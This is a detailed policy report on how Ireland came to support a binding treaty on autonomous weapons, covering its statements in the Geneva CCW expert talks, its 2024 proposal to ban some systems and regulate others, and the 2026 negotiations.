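# Ireland's support for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

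## How Ireland came to support a treaty

Ireland wants a legally binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of armed conflict and regulate all others. Minister of state Catherine Ardagh told the upper house of the Irish parliament in June 2026 that the draft text under discussion in Geneva is enough for states to start negotiating a treaty (Seanad Éireann, *Parliamentary Debates*, 2026).

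### The weapons

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) told Irish parliamentarians that such a weapon applies force in response to what its sensors detect rather than to a human command. With an ordinary armed drone, a pilot watches a video feed, picks the target and decides to fire. Senator Nessa Cosgrove gave Seanad Éireann the contrasting example of small four-rotor drones, which Cosgrove said the Ukrainian military had confirmed using against Russian soldiers. Troops choose when and where to launch the drone, then have no further connection to it. Its software searches for targets and attacks what it finds, without anyone choosing the particular person it attacks.

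Much military AI falls outside this definition. Software that lists suspected fighters or recommends buildings to strike is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person decides on the attack. Senator Tom Clonan made this distinction in the same debate. He said targeting systems had let the United States and Israel make up to 1,000 battlefield decisions a day in their air campaign against Iran, but that humans still controlled them. Other senators treated the two kinds of system as the same. The distinction is slight in practice, because an officer with twenty seconds to approve a target may be doing little more than pressing a button.

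Most of Ireland's statements centre on "human control". Human Rights Watch breaks this down into the ability to understand how a system works, to predict what it will do, and to limit the time and space in which it operates. Diplomats argue over which adjective to put before the phrase, such as "meaningful", "effective" or "context-appropriate".

UN documents usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Ireland is among the states that have objected to the word "lethal", because a weapon that maims people or wrecks a civilian building without killing anyone raises the same legal problem. The working description in the Geneva talks, which Ardagh read to the Seanad, now covers any weapon, together with the technology built into it, that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening, whether or not anyone dies. It also includes systems whose target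 profiles humans programmed in advance.

### The Convention, the expert group and the consensus rule

States have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, Keane (2016), Ireland's deputy director for disarmament, called it a "dynamic convention", able to respond as methods of warfare change. It can do this because the Convention itself contains general provisions, while its bans and restrictions are in five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon or hazard. Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, and amended Protocol II deals with mines. States adopted another protocol, which bans lasers designed to blind, before those lasers had reached the battlefield. Pakistan, the first country to call for a ban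 on autonomous weapons, cited that precedent in 2013. A state that joins the Convention chooses which protocols to accept, so members can add a new weapon without reopening the old rules. A treaty on autonomous weapons agreed in this forum would most naturally be a sixth protocol.

The Convention's members meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years, most recently in November 2026. Between meetings, the Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) does the detailed work. It cannot make law. Government delegations discuss the subject, draft text and send recommendations to the members, who decide what to do with them. The group's latest mandate, which ran to November 2026, was to agree a set of elements for a future instrument without settling whether that instrument would be binding. From 2024, its Dutch chair revised those elements from session to session in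 a document called the rolling text. Progress before 2024 had been slow. In *Autonomous weapons* (2023), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, described the result of nearly ten years of discussion as a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations.

Both the expert group and the Convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that every other state supports. In November 2026, Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries involved will go on talking until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). A country-by-country survey that Human Rights Watch published in August 2020 found that Russia had already consistently opposed binding rules, arguing that existing law covers highly autonomous weapons. At the members' meeting of November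 2025 there was no general exchange of views, so Ireland had to file its speech as a working paper. In it, Ireland (2025) complained that "misuse of the practice of consensus" was blocking meaningful discussion of several matters and damaging the Convention.

States might eventually agree on a treaty or something weaker. A treaty binds the states that join it, and they usually have to change their own law to match. Ireland's Cluster Munitions and Anti-Personnel Mines Act 2008 gave effect to two such treaties and copied its definitions from them. In June 2026 the government relied on this practice when it called a senators' bill to ban autonomous weapons in Irish law premature, though it did not oppose the bill.

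A political declaration, by contrast, is a public promise that creates no legal obligation, though other governments can embarrass states that endorse it and then ignore it. Ireland has used this form with some success. Governments adopted a declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas in Dublin in 2022, and 90 states have endorsed it. Ireland also endorsed a US-led declaration on the military use of AI in November 2023. In a parliamentary answer of April 2024, the government mentioned that endorsement and warned that unconstrained military AI, and the loss of human control it would bring, would create "unacceptable risks to civilians" (Oireachtas, 2024).

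### Human control first, 2014 to 2018

Ireland did not call for new law in its early statements. In November 2014, six months after the Convention's first expert meeting on autonomous weapons, O’Halloran Bernstein (2014), speaking for the foreign ministry in *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, called the concept of meaningful human control "essential" and said that it needed further and deeper consideration. The decisive question might be whether such weapons were acceptable under the principles of humanity and, if so, under what conditions. Ireland left that question open and asked for another meeting, with documents, lasting five days instead of four.

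In the same speech, Ireland said that police forces might one day use autonomous weapons, which the Convention could not easily address because its mandate does not extend to law enforcement. A soldier in war may lawfully kill an enemy combatant on sight, but human rights law is stricter and allows the police to use lethal force only where it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Ireland therefore wanted the UN Human Rights Council to take up the subject as well, though not as a way to bypass the Convention. It returned to the proposal in April and November 2015.

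By April 2015 the principle had become Ireland's "starting position". In *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, O’Halloran Bernstein (2015) said that weapons should remain under effective human control and that states should discuss the technology within the framework of humanitarian and human rights law. Ireland agreed that definitions would help but did not want the legal and ethical questions to wait for them, because delegations could easily spend years on the technical characteristics of weapons that mostly did not exist yet. That year Ireland also contributed to a research project on autonomous technologies at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

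Ireland's choice of adjective for human control seems to have meant little at this stage. At the members' meeting of November 2015, Ireland's ambassador in Geneva spoke of "effective" human control (O'Brien 2015, *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*). The ambassador's deputy said "meaningful" in an otherwise almost identical statement at the same meeting (Cullen 2015, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Ireland would hardly have used both words within two days if it had seen a legal difference between them. O'Brien did, however, sharpen the older question slightly by asking whether such weapons were acceptable "at all".

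Ireland's support for an expert group grew steadily firmer. In April 2015 it mentioned such a group as a possibility. By November Cullen fully supported the idea and proposed that the group meet for at least a week in 2016 and report to that year's review conference. Cullen also backed greater transparency and wider use of Article 36 reviews, in which governments check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. Keane strongly endorsed the expert group again in August 2016. At the review conference that December, O’Brien (2016), in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, asked for the group to meet in 2017 and explore options, adding that this did not rule out work on human rights aspects elsewhere. The conference set up the group. The titles in Government of Ireland's *Disarmament and Non Proliferation* show that the next ambassador, Michael Gaffey, addressed it in 2017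 and 2018, and that Ireland also made a separate statement on human-machine interaction in 2018.

None of the six statements Ireland made from November 2014 to December 2016 asked for a ban or a treaty. Pakistan had already called for a ban in May 2013, and Ecuador did so a year later. *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2019), compiled by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, listed thirty states that had called for a ban by October 2019, including Austria but not Ireland.

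### The parliamentary answer of September 2019

Thomas Pringle, a member of the Dáil, Ireland's lower house, asked whether Ireland would join the 29 countries then calling for a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons before an arms race began. The foreign minister's written reply of 17 September 2019 is the clearest account of Irish policy before the country came to support a treaty (Oireachtas, 2019).

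The minister did not endorse a treaty, but did not clearly reject one either. The minister called autonomous weapons one of "the most pressing issues facing the disarmament agenda" and said they might breach humanitarian and human rights law, reshape warfare and widen the gap in power between states. "Tangible international responses" were urgently needed, and the minister wanted them to come from the expert group, which had met the month before, endorsed a set of guiding principles and given itself two more years. The minister acknowledged that the group struggled to reach consensus, but saw an advantage in its membership of 125 countries, which included those most likely to build the weapons. A treaty that those countries did not join would not bind the most likely users.

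The government thought a political declaration was the outcome "most likely to secure agreement" in the short term. It also saw value in an internationally agreed legal instrument "designed to ensure human control over autonomous weapon systems". It did not see a consensus emerging for a pre-emptive ban, which would prohibit the weapons before armies had them.

Two of these sentences are forecasts of what other governments would accept. Only the sentence on a legal instrument gives the minister's view of what would be worth having, and that view was favourable. Ireland already liked the idea of binding rules in 2019, so its later support for a treaty was not a reversal. At the time, it thought a declaration was more likely, and it declined to join a campaign that it expected to fail in a forum where everyone must agree. The minister did not say whether Ireland would have wanted a complete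 ban if one had been achievable.

States also had more options than Pringle's question allowed for, since a government could want binding law without wanting to ban every autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch noted that Luxembourg had called in March 2019 for a legally binding instrument that would oblige states to maintain human control over the use of force. Like Ireland, Luxembourg was not among the thirty states on the campaign's list. Ireland saw value in a legal instrument with much the same purpose.

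### From seeing value in a treaty to calling for one

Ireland began calling for a treaty sometime between September 2019 and November 2025. In September 2019, it still expected a declaration in the near term. Ireland made a submission to the UN Secretary-General on autonomous weapons in 2024. In a working paper filed in November 2025, it joined "global calls to urgently establish legally binding rules on autonomous weapons systems", including a prohibition of certain systems.

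The most likely turning point is 2021, though the evidence is circumstantial. The two extra years ran out then, with a review conference due in December, and states had to say what they wanted. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described a dispute over whether existing international law was clear enough or whether autonomous weapons called for new rules, standards or best practices, possibly binding ones. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists four options that delegations put to the expert group that year: a binding instrument, a political declaration, clarification of how existing obligations apply, or no further legal measures. The group could not even agree on how to report its discussion. But Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that most of the Convention's members called for a new binding instrument at the group's session of September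 and October, while a minority held that existing law was sufficient. The forecast behind Ireland's 2019 answer was now partly out of date, because a treaty had majority support, though still not consensus.

Ireland submitted a national paper to that session, and a joint one with Austria, Brazil, Chile, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand. *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an index kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists who submitted each paper but not what it called for. Ireland's choice of partners suggests that it may have favoured a treaty, since five of the six had asked for a ban or a binding instrument by 2019. But the sixth, New Zealand, had said that year that it would work with existing law, so joining the group did not prove that a government wanted a treaty. This evidence shows only that Ireland was working closely with treaty supporters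 by 2021.

It is even harder to say why Ireland moved, because neither the 2019 answer nor the 2025 paper gives a reason for the change. In 2025 Ireland called the matter urgent because autonomous weapons risked developing faster than the effort to understand and regulate them. But the minister had voiced the same worry in 2019, when the government still expected no more than a declaration in the short term. In 2025 Ireland also pointed to the urgency that the General Assembly, the Secretary-General, the Red Cross and civil society had expressed. This shows whose calls Ireland was joining, but doesn't explain why its position changed.

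The principle had hardened by December 2023, when the government said in a parliamentary answer, published in the Oireachtas record, that human beings must make decisions about the use of force and that systems without human control "must not be developed, deployed or used". Nine years earlier, Ireland had asked under what conditions such weapons might be acceptable. It now required human control and applied that condition to development as well as use, so a state could not build a weapon without it even to keep in storage. The answer also said that these weapons raise "important challenges with respect to human control and judgement", which follows almost word for word a 2022 working paper by Argentina and 22 other states, including Ireland.

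The answer also named the expert group as the main forum and mentioned Ireland's recent co-sponsorship of an Austrian resolution at the General Assembly. It did not mention a treaty or binding rules, even though Ireland was already rejecting a whole class of weapons outright. In June 2026, Ardagh repeated the three prohibitions almost verbatim and called for a binding instrument in the same speech.

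## What Ireland wants the treaty to prohibit and regulate

On 24 May 2024, in response to the UN Secretary-General's invitation for governments to send in their views, Ireland backed "legally binding rules and guidelines" on autonomous weapons. It also backed the two-tier approach, which would ban some of these weapons and regulate others. Ireland's submission, about four pages long, is the most detailed account of what it wants a treaty to contain.

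### Defining the weapons by function

Ireland treats autonomy as a function a weapon can have, rather than as a type of weapon. A crew can switch a gun between manual and automatic fire, and a manufacturer can give an existing drone an autonomous mode with a software update. Ireland therefore argued that states should prohibit or regulate the integration of autonomy into weapons. It expected any definition based on fixed technical characteristics to go out of date quickly.

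Ireland borrowed the ICRC's working definition, which depends only on whether a weapon can select and engage targets by itself once activated. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, so it covers old and simple machines as well as new ones. Several other governments told the Secretary-General that certain anti-aircraft and missile-defence systems should be excluded because they are defensive, follow fixed rules and have been in service for decades without legal controversy. Ireland made no exception for them. It can accept a wide definition because it does not want to ban everything the definition covers.

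Ireland then listed four features that cause it acute concern, adding that the list was not complete:

- the ability to run through a targeting cycle, with the aim of applying force, without human intervention
- the ability to switch to a lethal mode without human intervention
- the ability to redefine the mission or objective without human intervention
- the inability of people to interrupt or deactivate the autonomous mode

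Ireland presented these as warning signs and did not say that any one of them should be enough for a ban. The ability to complete a targeting cycle, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, could hardly be enough, because practically every weapon that meets the ICRC definition has it. The ability to redefine a mission is a much narrower problem, because a weapon that has it may attack things that no commander chose.

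### Three grounds for a ban, and limits on the rest

Ireland wants the treaty to ban three kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, including the rules on distinction, proportionality and unnecessary suffering. The second is weapons that are not sufficiently predictable, controllable or understandable. The third is weapons that can select and engage targets without the degree of human control needed to ensure compliance with humanitarian law.

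All other autonomous weapons would remain legal under multilateral regulation. States would have to maintain human control and limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. Ireland suggested no figures for these limits and did not define "sufficiently" predictable, so negotiators would have to settle most of the hard cases.

Two of the three grounds depend on humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict. Ireland had pointed out in 2014 that police use is a separate issue. In its own 2024 submission, Austria wanted the rules to draw on human rights law too, because it thought these weapons were highly likely to be used outside armed conflict. Ireland agreed that human rights law applies in full, but did not make a breach of it a ground for a ban. Under Ireland's proposal, an autonomous weapon used by police would most clearly be unlawful if it were unpredictable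 or uncontrollable.

### What human control requires

Ireland said that humans must exert "full control" over these systems and keep the ability to intervene, interrupt and deactivate them throughout their life cycles. It also wanted states to consider whether humans retain control over identifying, selecting and engaging targets. These demands appear to contradict the definition of an autonomous weapon, which needs no human intervention once activated. If control meant that a person had to approve each target, the ban would cover every autonomous weapon and leave nothing to regulate.

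The submission makes more sense if read to mean that people exercise much of their control before launch, by deciding what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and that they must be able to stop it after launch. Ireland came close to saying this when it asked for environmental limits to ensure that decisions made during planning hold until the attack is over. It also asked whether a system has enough situational awareness to interpret its surroundings correctly, and whether it identifies and engages targets reliably.

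Ireland insists on human involvement because humanitarian law calls for value judgments in a particular context, which it believes machines cannot make. It argued that machines lack common sense and may rely on biased, incomplete or inappropriate data. Commanders and operators would therefore need information and training on any new functions or parameters before they deployed or used a system. A human chain of command would have to cover the system's whole life cycle, with a clear line of responsibility from the reason for deploying the weapon to the consequences of using it.

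Ireland also extended responsibility to developers and manufacturers, but did not say whether they should face criminal charges, civil claims or something else. A treaty that left this open could declare developers responsible and still leave a victim's family unable to take anyone to court. Human Rights Watch told Irish parliamentarians in April 2026 that it would be hard to hold an operator criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operator cannot understand, and that there are also legal obstacles to suing programmers.

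Austria's conditions for control are similar but more specific in places. Austria would also limit the number of engagements, and it expects an operator to be able to assess the foreseeable effects of an attack on legal and moral grounds.

### Bias in the data

Ireland's submission was short but gave considerable space to biased data. This part summarised a joint paper, *Addressing bias in autonomous weapons*, which Ireland had sent to the expert group in March 2024 with Austria, Belgium, Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Luxembourg, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay. The ten states were concerned that a machine trained on skewed data will reproduce the skew when it selects whom or what to attack.

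The evidence cited came from civilian uses of AI. A 2016 study found that software for predicting whether offenders would reoffend gave uneven results by race and gender. Image and voice recognition programs were significantly less likely to recognise women of colour. A review of 133 biased AI systems, used in various economic sectors between 1988 and 2021, found gender bias in 59 of them and both gender and racial bias in 34. An opinion article in the Khaleej Times cited the same figures, also as evidence about civilian applications.

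The review covered only systems that were biased in some way, so its 44% figure for gender bias does not apply to AI systems in general. The figures also do not measure how often a weapon would misidentify someone. The link to warfare comes from a UNIDIR report, which Ireland cited to warn that a weapon might misrecognise women of colour more often than other people, or might classify civilian men as combatants because men have traditionally done the fighting. The second error would be a direct failure to distinguish civilians from combatants, and in many wars it could endanger most of the adult men in a town.

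The ten states recommended comprehensive tests and reviews to find and correct bias, including tests against benchmarks for gender, age and race in situations unlike those in the training data. They wanted developers to document why and how they collected each data set and what they recommend using it for. They also recommended teaching everyone who tests or uses a system about bias.

Bode (2024), in *Falling under the radar*, wrote that the expert group had its most substantive discussion of bias so far that March, but argued that technical solutions are not enough because bias is as much a social problem as a technical one. This objection applies to most of the ten states' list. Testing may reveal that a system treats men of a certain age as fighters, but someone still has to decide whether age and sex should be part of a target profile. An article on the Red Cross's law and policy blog,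 *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), added that faster systems leave users less time, if any, to notice a flawed recommendation.

### Three invented cases

Three invented cases illustrate how Ireland's scheme would work. None of them comes from Ireland's submission.

Some warships have a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The crew switches it to automatic when it expects an attack, and the gun then fires at anything that approaches with the speed and path of a missile. The gun is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC definition and completes a targeting cycle by itself. Ireland would regulate it rather than prohibit it, because the crew understands how it behaves, has chosen what it may shoot at and can switch it off. The main concern would be a civilian aircraft that matched the speed and path of a missile, so a crew might have to keep the automatic mode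 off near a busy airport.

In the second case, a commander sends a drone to search a small area of open farmland for thirty minutes and attack only tanks. It could also pass, provided it recognises tanks reliably. The limits on time and area matter because the drone cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so the commander must do so before launch, and that assessment must remain true until the drone has finished. Senator Alice-Mary Higgins gave Seanad Éireann the example of a school bus pulling up beside a target. This is much less likely in half an hour on empty farmland than in a week along a main road. Even so, the commander must be able to call off the attack. If enemy jamming cut the radio link and the drone carried on, it would have one of the four features that worry Ireland most, and a strict reading of "full control" would rule it out.

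The third weapon is a munition that circles over a city, searches for people to attack and cannot be recalled. It could not reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, and nobody could stop it when it made a mistake. Ireland would ban it because it fails to comply with humanitarian law and lacks human control, and probably also because it is unpredictable.

The *Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Bill 2026*, which Higgins and three other senators introduced in May 2026, would treat all three weapons alike. Developing, acquiring or using one would be an offence, with a maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a fine of €1 million. Ardagh objected in June that this did not fit the government's aim of banning some systems and regulating others. Senator Fiona O'Loughlin of Fianna Fáil, one of the governing parties, noted that the senators had taken their definition from the ICRC,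 which does not want to ban every autonomous weapon.

### Weapons that target people

If the drone over the farmland hunted soldiers instead of tanks, with the same limits and a working radio link, its legality would depend on how well it could apply the law, because none of Ireland's three grounds mentions people as targets. Applying the law would be hard. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, and Human Rights Watch told the Irish parliamentarians that machines would have difficulty interpreting cues such as tone of voice and body language. But if a manufacturer could show that its drone made these distinctions reliably, Ireland's 2024 scheme would allow armies to use it within limits.

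Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people, however accurate the weapons are. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed the call for a binding instrument in August 2026, as reported in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Austria's position is somewhere between the two. It would ban systems that select and engage people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person" and the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. If any machine that selects a person to kill violates that person's dignity, Austria wants the same ban as the ICRC. But the phrase "in a manner" suggests that some ways of selecting and engaging people might be acceptable, and a government that wanted to keep such a drone would surely rely on those words.

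Ireland shares much of the moral concern behind these bans. In its submission, it lists loss of dignity and dehumanisation among the risks, and associates itself with the chair's summary of Austria's Vienna conference, which also raised dignity. It describes handing value-based judgments about force to a machine as "neither legally feasible nor ethically desirable". Ireland did not explain why it stopped short of a separate ban. It may have thought that rules tied to existing humanitarian law would attract more governments, but this is a guess.

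Ireland does not seem to have changed its position since. Its *Working paper* (2025) called for a ban on "certain systems" without singling out weapons aimed at people, and Ardagh's speech to the Seanad in June 2026 did not single them out either. Ireland was content to negotiate from the rolling text, although *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in an online consultation in January 2026 were still asking the chair to add an explicit ban on systems that target people. Ireland could still support such a ban once negotiations began.

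In April 2026, Professor Barry O'Sullivan, a member of an international commission on military AI, told the Irish parliament's AI committee that there was broad international support for this ban on fully autonomous weapons that target humans. On 21 April, Deputy Paul Murphy asked him which states were opposed. According to the transcript in VideoParliament's *Paul Murphy* (2026), O'Sullivan replied that there was little agreement in the Geneva expert group, but that every military person he had discussed it with wanted these weapons "absolutely banned". Private remarks by military personnel are weak evidence of what their governments would sign.

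At the same hearing, Higgins complained that the Department of Defence "didn't seem to know" Ireland's position on autonomous weapons when asked about it the week before. A witness thought there might have been a misunderstanding and said Ireland's clear position was that these weapons "have no place in any civilised military" (VideoParliament's *Alice-Mary Higgins* (2026)). That was not quite right, because Ireland's scheme would let a navy keep its missile-defence gun.

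A week later, Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard law lecturer speaking for Human Rights Watch, asked the committee to support a treaty that would prohibit both systems that inherently operate without meaningful human control and systems that target people. She said Ireland was one of more than 70 countries that want negotiations to begin, and urged members to press the government on what concrete steps it would take.

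### Israel's objection and what a treaty would add

Israel rejects the legal basis of Ireland's scheme. In its reply to the Secretary-General, sent on the same day as Ireland's, it said that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for any future use of these weapons in armed conflict. It argued that no rule of international law requires human control over weapons. In its view, control, predictability and reliability may help an army obey the law, but they are not legal rules in themselves, and basing prohibitions on them would be a mistake. It also objected to judging a weapon by its capabilities alone, without considering where an army would use it and what role people would play. It said autonomous weapons could help armies comply with the law.

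Ireland agrees with part of this. It considers weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law to be "de facto already prohibited", and wants new rules to clarify how the law applies to the rest. But it also believes that compliance requires human judgment. Existing law offers some support for this view. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, which seems to require a person who is watching the attack and can stop it. Israel could answer that a machine might detect the mistake and break off the attack by itself. The law does not clearly exclude this, because its drafters assumed that people would make the decisions.

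If Israel is right that the law does not require human control, states that want such a requirement need a treaty to create it. Israel's point is a good argument against claiming that the duty already exists, but it does not show that the duty would be a bad idea.

A treaty would change very little for the ship's gun, but more for the munition over the city. Existing law already prohibits that attack, but it might not prohibit the munition itself. Its owner could claim to be keeping it for a remote battlefield with no civilians, and Israel's emphasis on context would support that defence. Ireland's rule on human control would ban the munition wherever its owner meant to use it.

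Regulation would probably make the most practical difference for the drone that hunts tanks. Attackers must already take precautions to protect civilians, but no existing rule sets a time limit on such a drone's search or requires a working link to its operator. Ardagh told the Seanad that many states currently rely on their own military policies and doctrines, and that their interpretations may vary. A treaty could give them a common standard if negotiators agreed on more precise wording than Ireland offered in 2024. Only the Austrian or ICRC wording would add a specific rule for the drone that hunts soldiers.

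Even a binding treaty could leave important safeguards voluntary. According to Acheson, some participants complained in January 2026 that the rolling text only recommended legal reviews, testing and training, when it should require them. The ten states' proposals on bias depend heavily on testing and training. If a treaty kept that wording, a state could join it and still use a weapon without checking whether it misidentifies civilian men as soldiers.

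## Ireland's work in the Geneva expert talks

Ireland speaks often in the expert group but has made most of its proposals there jointly with other states. It signed a paper with eight other states in 2020 and another with 22 in 2022, and by September 2026 it was helping to draft a statement for 47 states. Because the group decides by consensus, such papers could not force a decision, but they showed how many governments agreed and on what.

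### Joint papers from 2020 to 2022

Ireland submitted a paper with Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand for the September 2020 session. According to Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021), Ireland cited the paper in the debate and called human control "intrinsically linked" to the ethical and moral side of the group's work. Ireland also described human control as a way to ensure accountability and was one of at least 16 states that spoke of "meaningful" control.

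The paper had little chance to influence anything. Many delegates joined online because of the pandemic, and only 56 of the Convention's 125 members took part. Russia stayed away and later insisted that the meeting had "no official status". The dispute over the meeting's status contributed to the last-minute postponement of the members' annual meeting in November, and the members did not agree on a programme of work until April 2021.

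Seven of the nine states submitted joint papers again in 2021, one before the summer and one for the autumn session. Belgium and Germany had dropped out, Belgium probably because a Belgian ambassador was now chairing the group. Germany wrote with France, according to the index kept by Reaching Critical Will. In June, Brazil, Chile and Mexico also filed a separate paper on a framework "conducive to a legally binding instrument", which Ireland did not sign. The three would hardly have needed their own paper if all seven had agreed on its position, so Ireland was probably still less committed to a binding treaty than they were that summer. The group ended the year without agreeing any recommendations.

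Switzerland (2022) introduced the next joint text on 11 March 2022, on behalf of 23 states including Ireland, and called it a set of "sign posts" for the group. In the version published that August, Argentina and 22 other states (2022) expressed "deep disappointment" at the failure of 2021. They warned that the Convention would remain a viable forum only if the talks produced a result that matched the problem's urgency. They committed to work together to prohibit autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements, and to agree on limits for the rest. They said voluntary measures, such as sharing national policies, could build confidence but were "not a replacement" for international rules.

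The signatories promised to work for a ban but did not promise to give up the weapons. The paper refers to "rules" and "limits" but never to a treaty. It stayed in use longer than its predecessors, and two years later Ireland reused the paper's limits on targets, duration, area and scale in its submission to the UN Secretary-General. Switzerland had invited other states to sign at any time, but five months later the paper still had the same 23 signatories. They did not include Brazil, Germany or any permanent member of the Security Council.

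### What "an instrument" gained

In 2023 the Convention's members told the expert group to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Because this wording left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, Russia and the United States could help write the text without conceding that it would be, while Ireland could treat it as the first draft of a treaty.

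Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, combined the proposals that states made in the first session of 2024 into a single rolling text, which he presented in the second. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, with many informal consultations in between, and mostly argued about the wording of that draft. By 2025 the draft had the two tiers that Ireland wanted.

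On 5 September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 39 members of the Convention, including Ireland, and three observer states. *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (Brazil, 2025) describes the rolling text as a "sufficient basis" for negotiations and says that negotiators could settle any disputes still open when the group's mandate ended. In November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a nearly identical text as a working paper for 42 members and two observers. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa were no longer listed.

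Both texts refer to negotiating "an instrument". In its own paper for the same meeting, Ireland (2025) asked for "legally binding rules", so the looser wording was a concession to others, and it attracted more signatories. Moyes (2025), writing for the British campaign group Article 36 in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, pointed out that France, Germany and 12 other NATO states signed in September. Even among Ireland's four co-authors, Switzerland was open to a mixture of legally and politically binding elements, and Norway wanted room for guidelines alongside the law.

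The list of states backing negotiations on the basis of the group's text kept growing, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 by September 2026. Seventy of them were members of the Convention, a majority of its membership. Some of the 76 had never explicitly supported a legal instrument, though, so the figure is a better measure of willingness to negotiate than of willingness to be bound.

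Because decisions required consensus, a majority could embarrass the objectors but not outvote them. Frustrated by this, Ireland complained in November 2025 that some states were misusing consensus. It called such behaviour "contrary to [the Convention's] spirit" but did not name the states. Moyes had already written that a veto by Russia, the United States or others was "possible (bordering on likely)".

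### The report of September 2026

At the March 2026 session, 41 countries supported negotiations on the rolling text, 26 of them for the first time. Automated Decision Research recorded statements from 49 countries and ranked Ireland seventh most active, behind Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States, Brazil and Australia.

The group's last session opened on 31 August. Brazil again read out a joint statement, this time for 47 states, which it had drafted with Ireland and Norway. The African members made a similar appeal. These statements supported the text as it stood at the start of the week, but it was weaker by the time the group adopted its report early on Saturday 5 September. Austria complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought in at the last minute.

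In den Bosch presented the group's report to a preparatory committee for the review conference the following week. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapons system is, which the group had never managed to agree on before. It affirms that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that complying with it requires "control and human judgment". It also lists measures to reduce risk, including the risk of bias, and states that people remain accountable. The group recommended that the review conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

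Ireland's own reaction is in a machine-made transcript of the committee's second day, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Ireland welcomed the description of the weapons and the passages on the human role, but called the elements an "agreed minimal basis". It regretted losing three things from the chair's draft of 5 June:

- the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable
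- the role of ethical perspectives
- legal reviews of systems after someone modifies them

Predictability mattered most to Ireland's scheme, because unpredictable weapons are one of the three kinds it wants to ban. The ICRC said a ban on such weapons had broad support in the group but was dropped. Norway named another measure that was dropped, a rule that a human must authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets. In 2024, Ireland had listed weapons that can redefine their own mission among its acute concerns.

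Delegations disagreed about whether the report still contained prohibitions. France found "clear prohibitions" in it and India thought it kept the two-tier approach, but Brazil said the prohibitions were diluted and Cuba said the two-tier approach was gone. The ICRC said the report mostly recalls general principles and rules of humanitarian law when it should have given specific guidance. That would explain the disagreement, because a clause can clearly prohibit a weapon without changing anything if existing law already forbids it. On that reading, what survived of the ban Ireland supports was the part it already regards as law.

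### What governments wanted next

Ireland told the committee that a "rollover" of the group's mandate, or more conceptual discussion, would run counter to the needs of the moment. On the first day it had asked for negotiations on "an instrument", and on the second it asked for a mandate to negotiate "a new protocol", which would be binding. The ICRC's delegate said even more bluntly that the old mandate was finished.

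Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States wanted the group to spend several more years clarifying how existing law applies, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It did not rule out an instrument, but its proposals would also have suited a government in no hurry to write one.

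Britain asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, but did not say whether it should be a mandate to negotiate. France said the mandate could be one to negotiate, but that it would work with others on any mandate that won consensus. Germany spoke of "advancing and deepening" work on a meaningful instrument. Peru, whose ambassador was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, wanted to turn the agreed elements into more specific rules on what to prohibit and what to regulate. It acknowledged that states still differed on the legal form.

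Ireland held the presidency of the Council of the EU in these months, but this gave it no visible role. According to the transcript of the opening day, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), the EU's own delegation spoke for the Union and Ireland spoke only "in a national capacity". The EU promised to build on the report but did not ask for a treaty, or even for negotiations, so Ireland's national statement went well beyond the common European one.

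### Russia's dispute over observers

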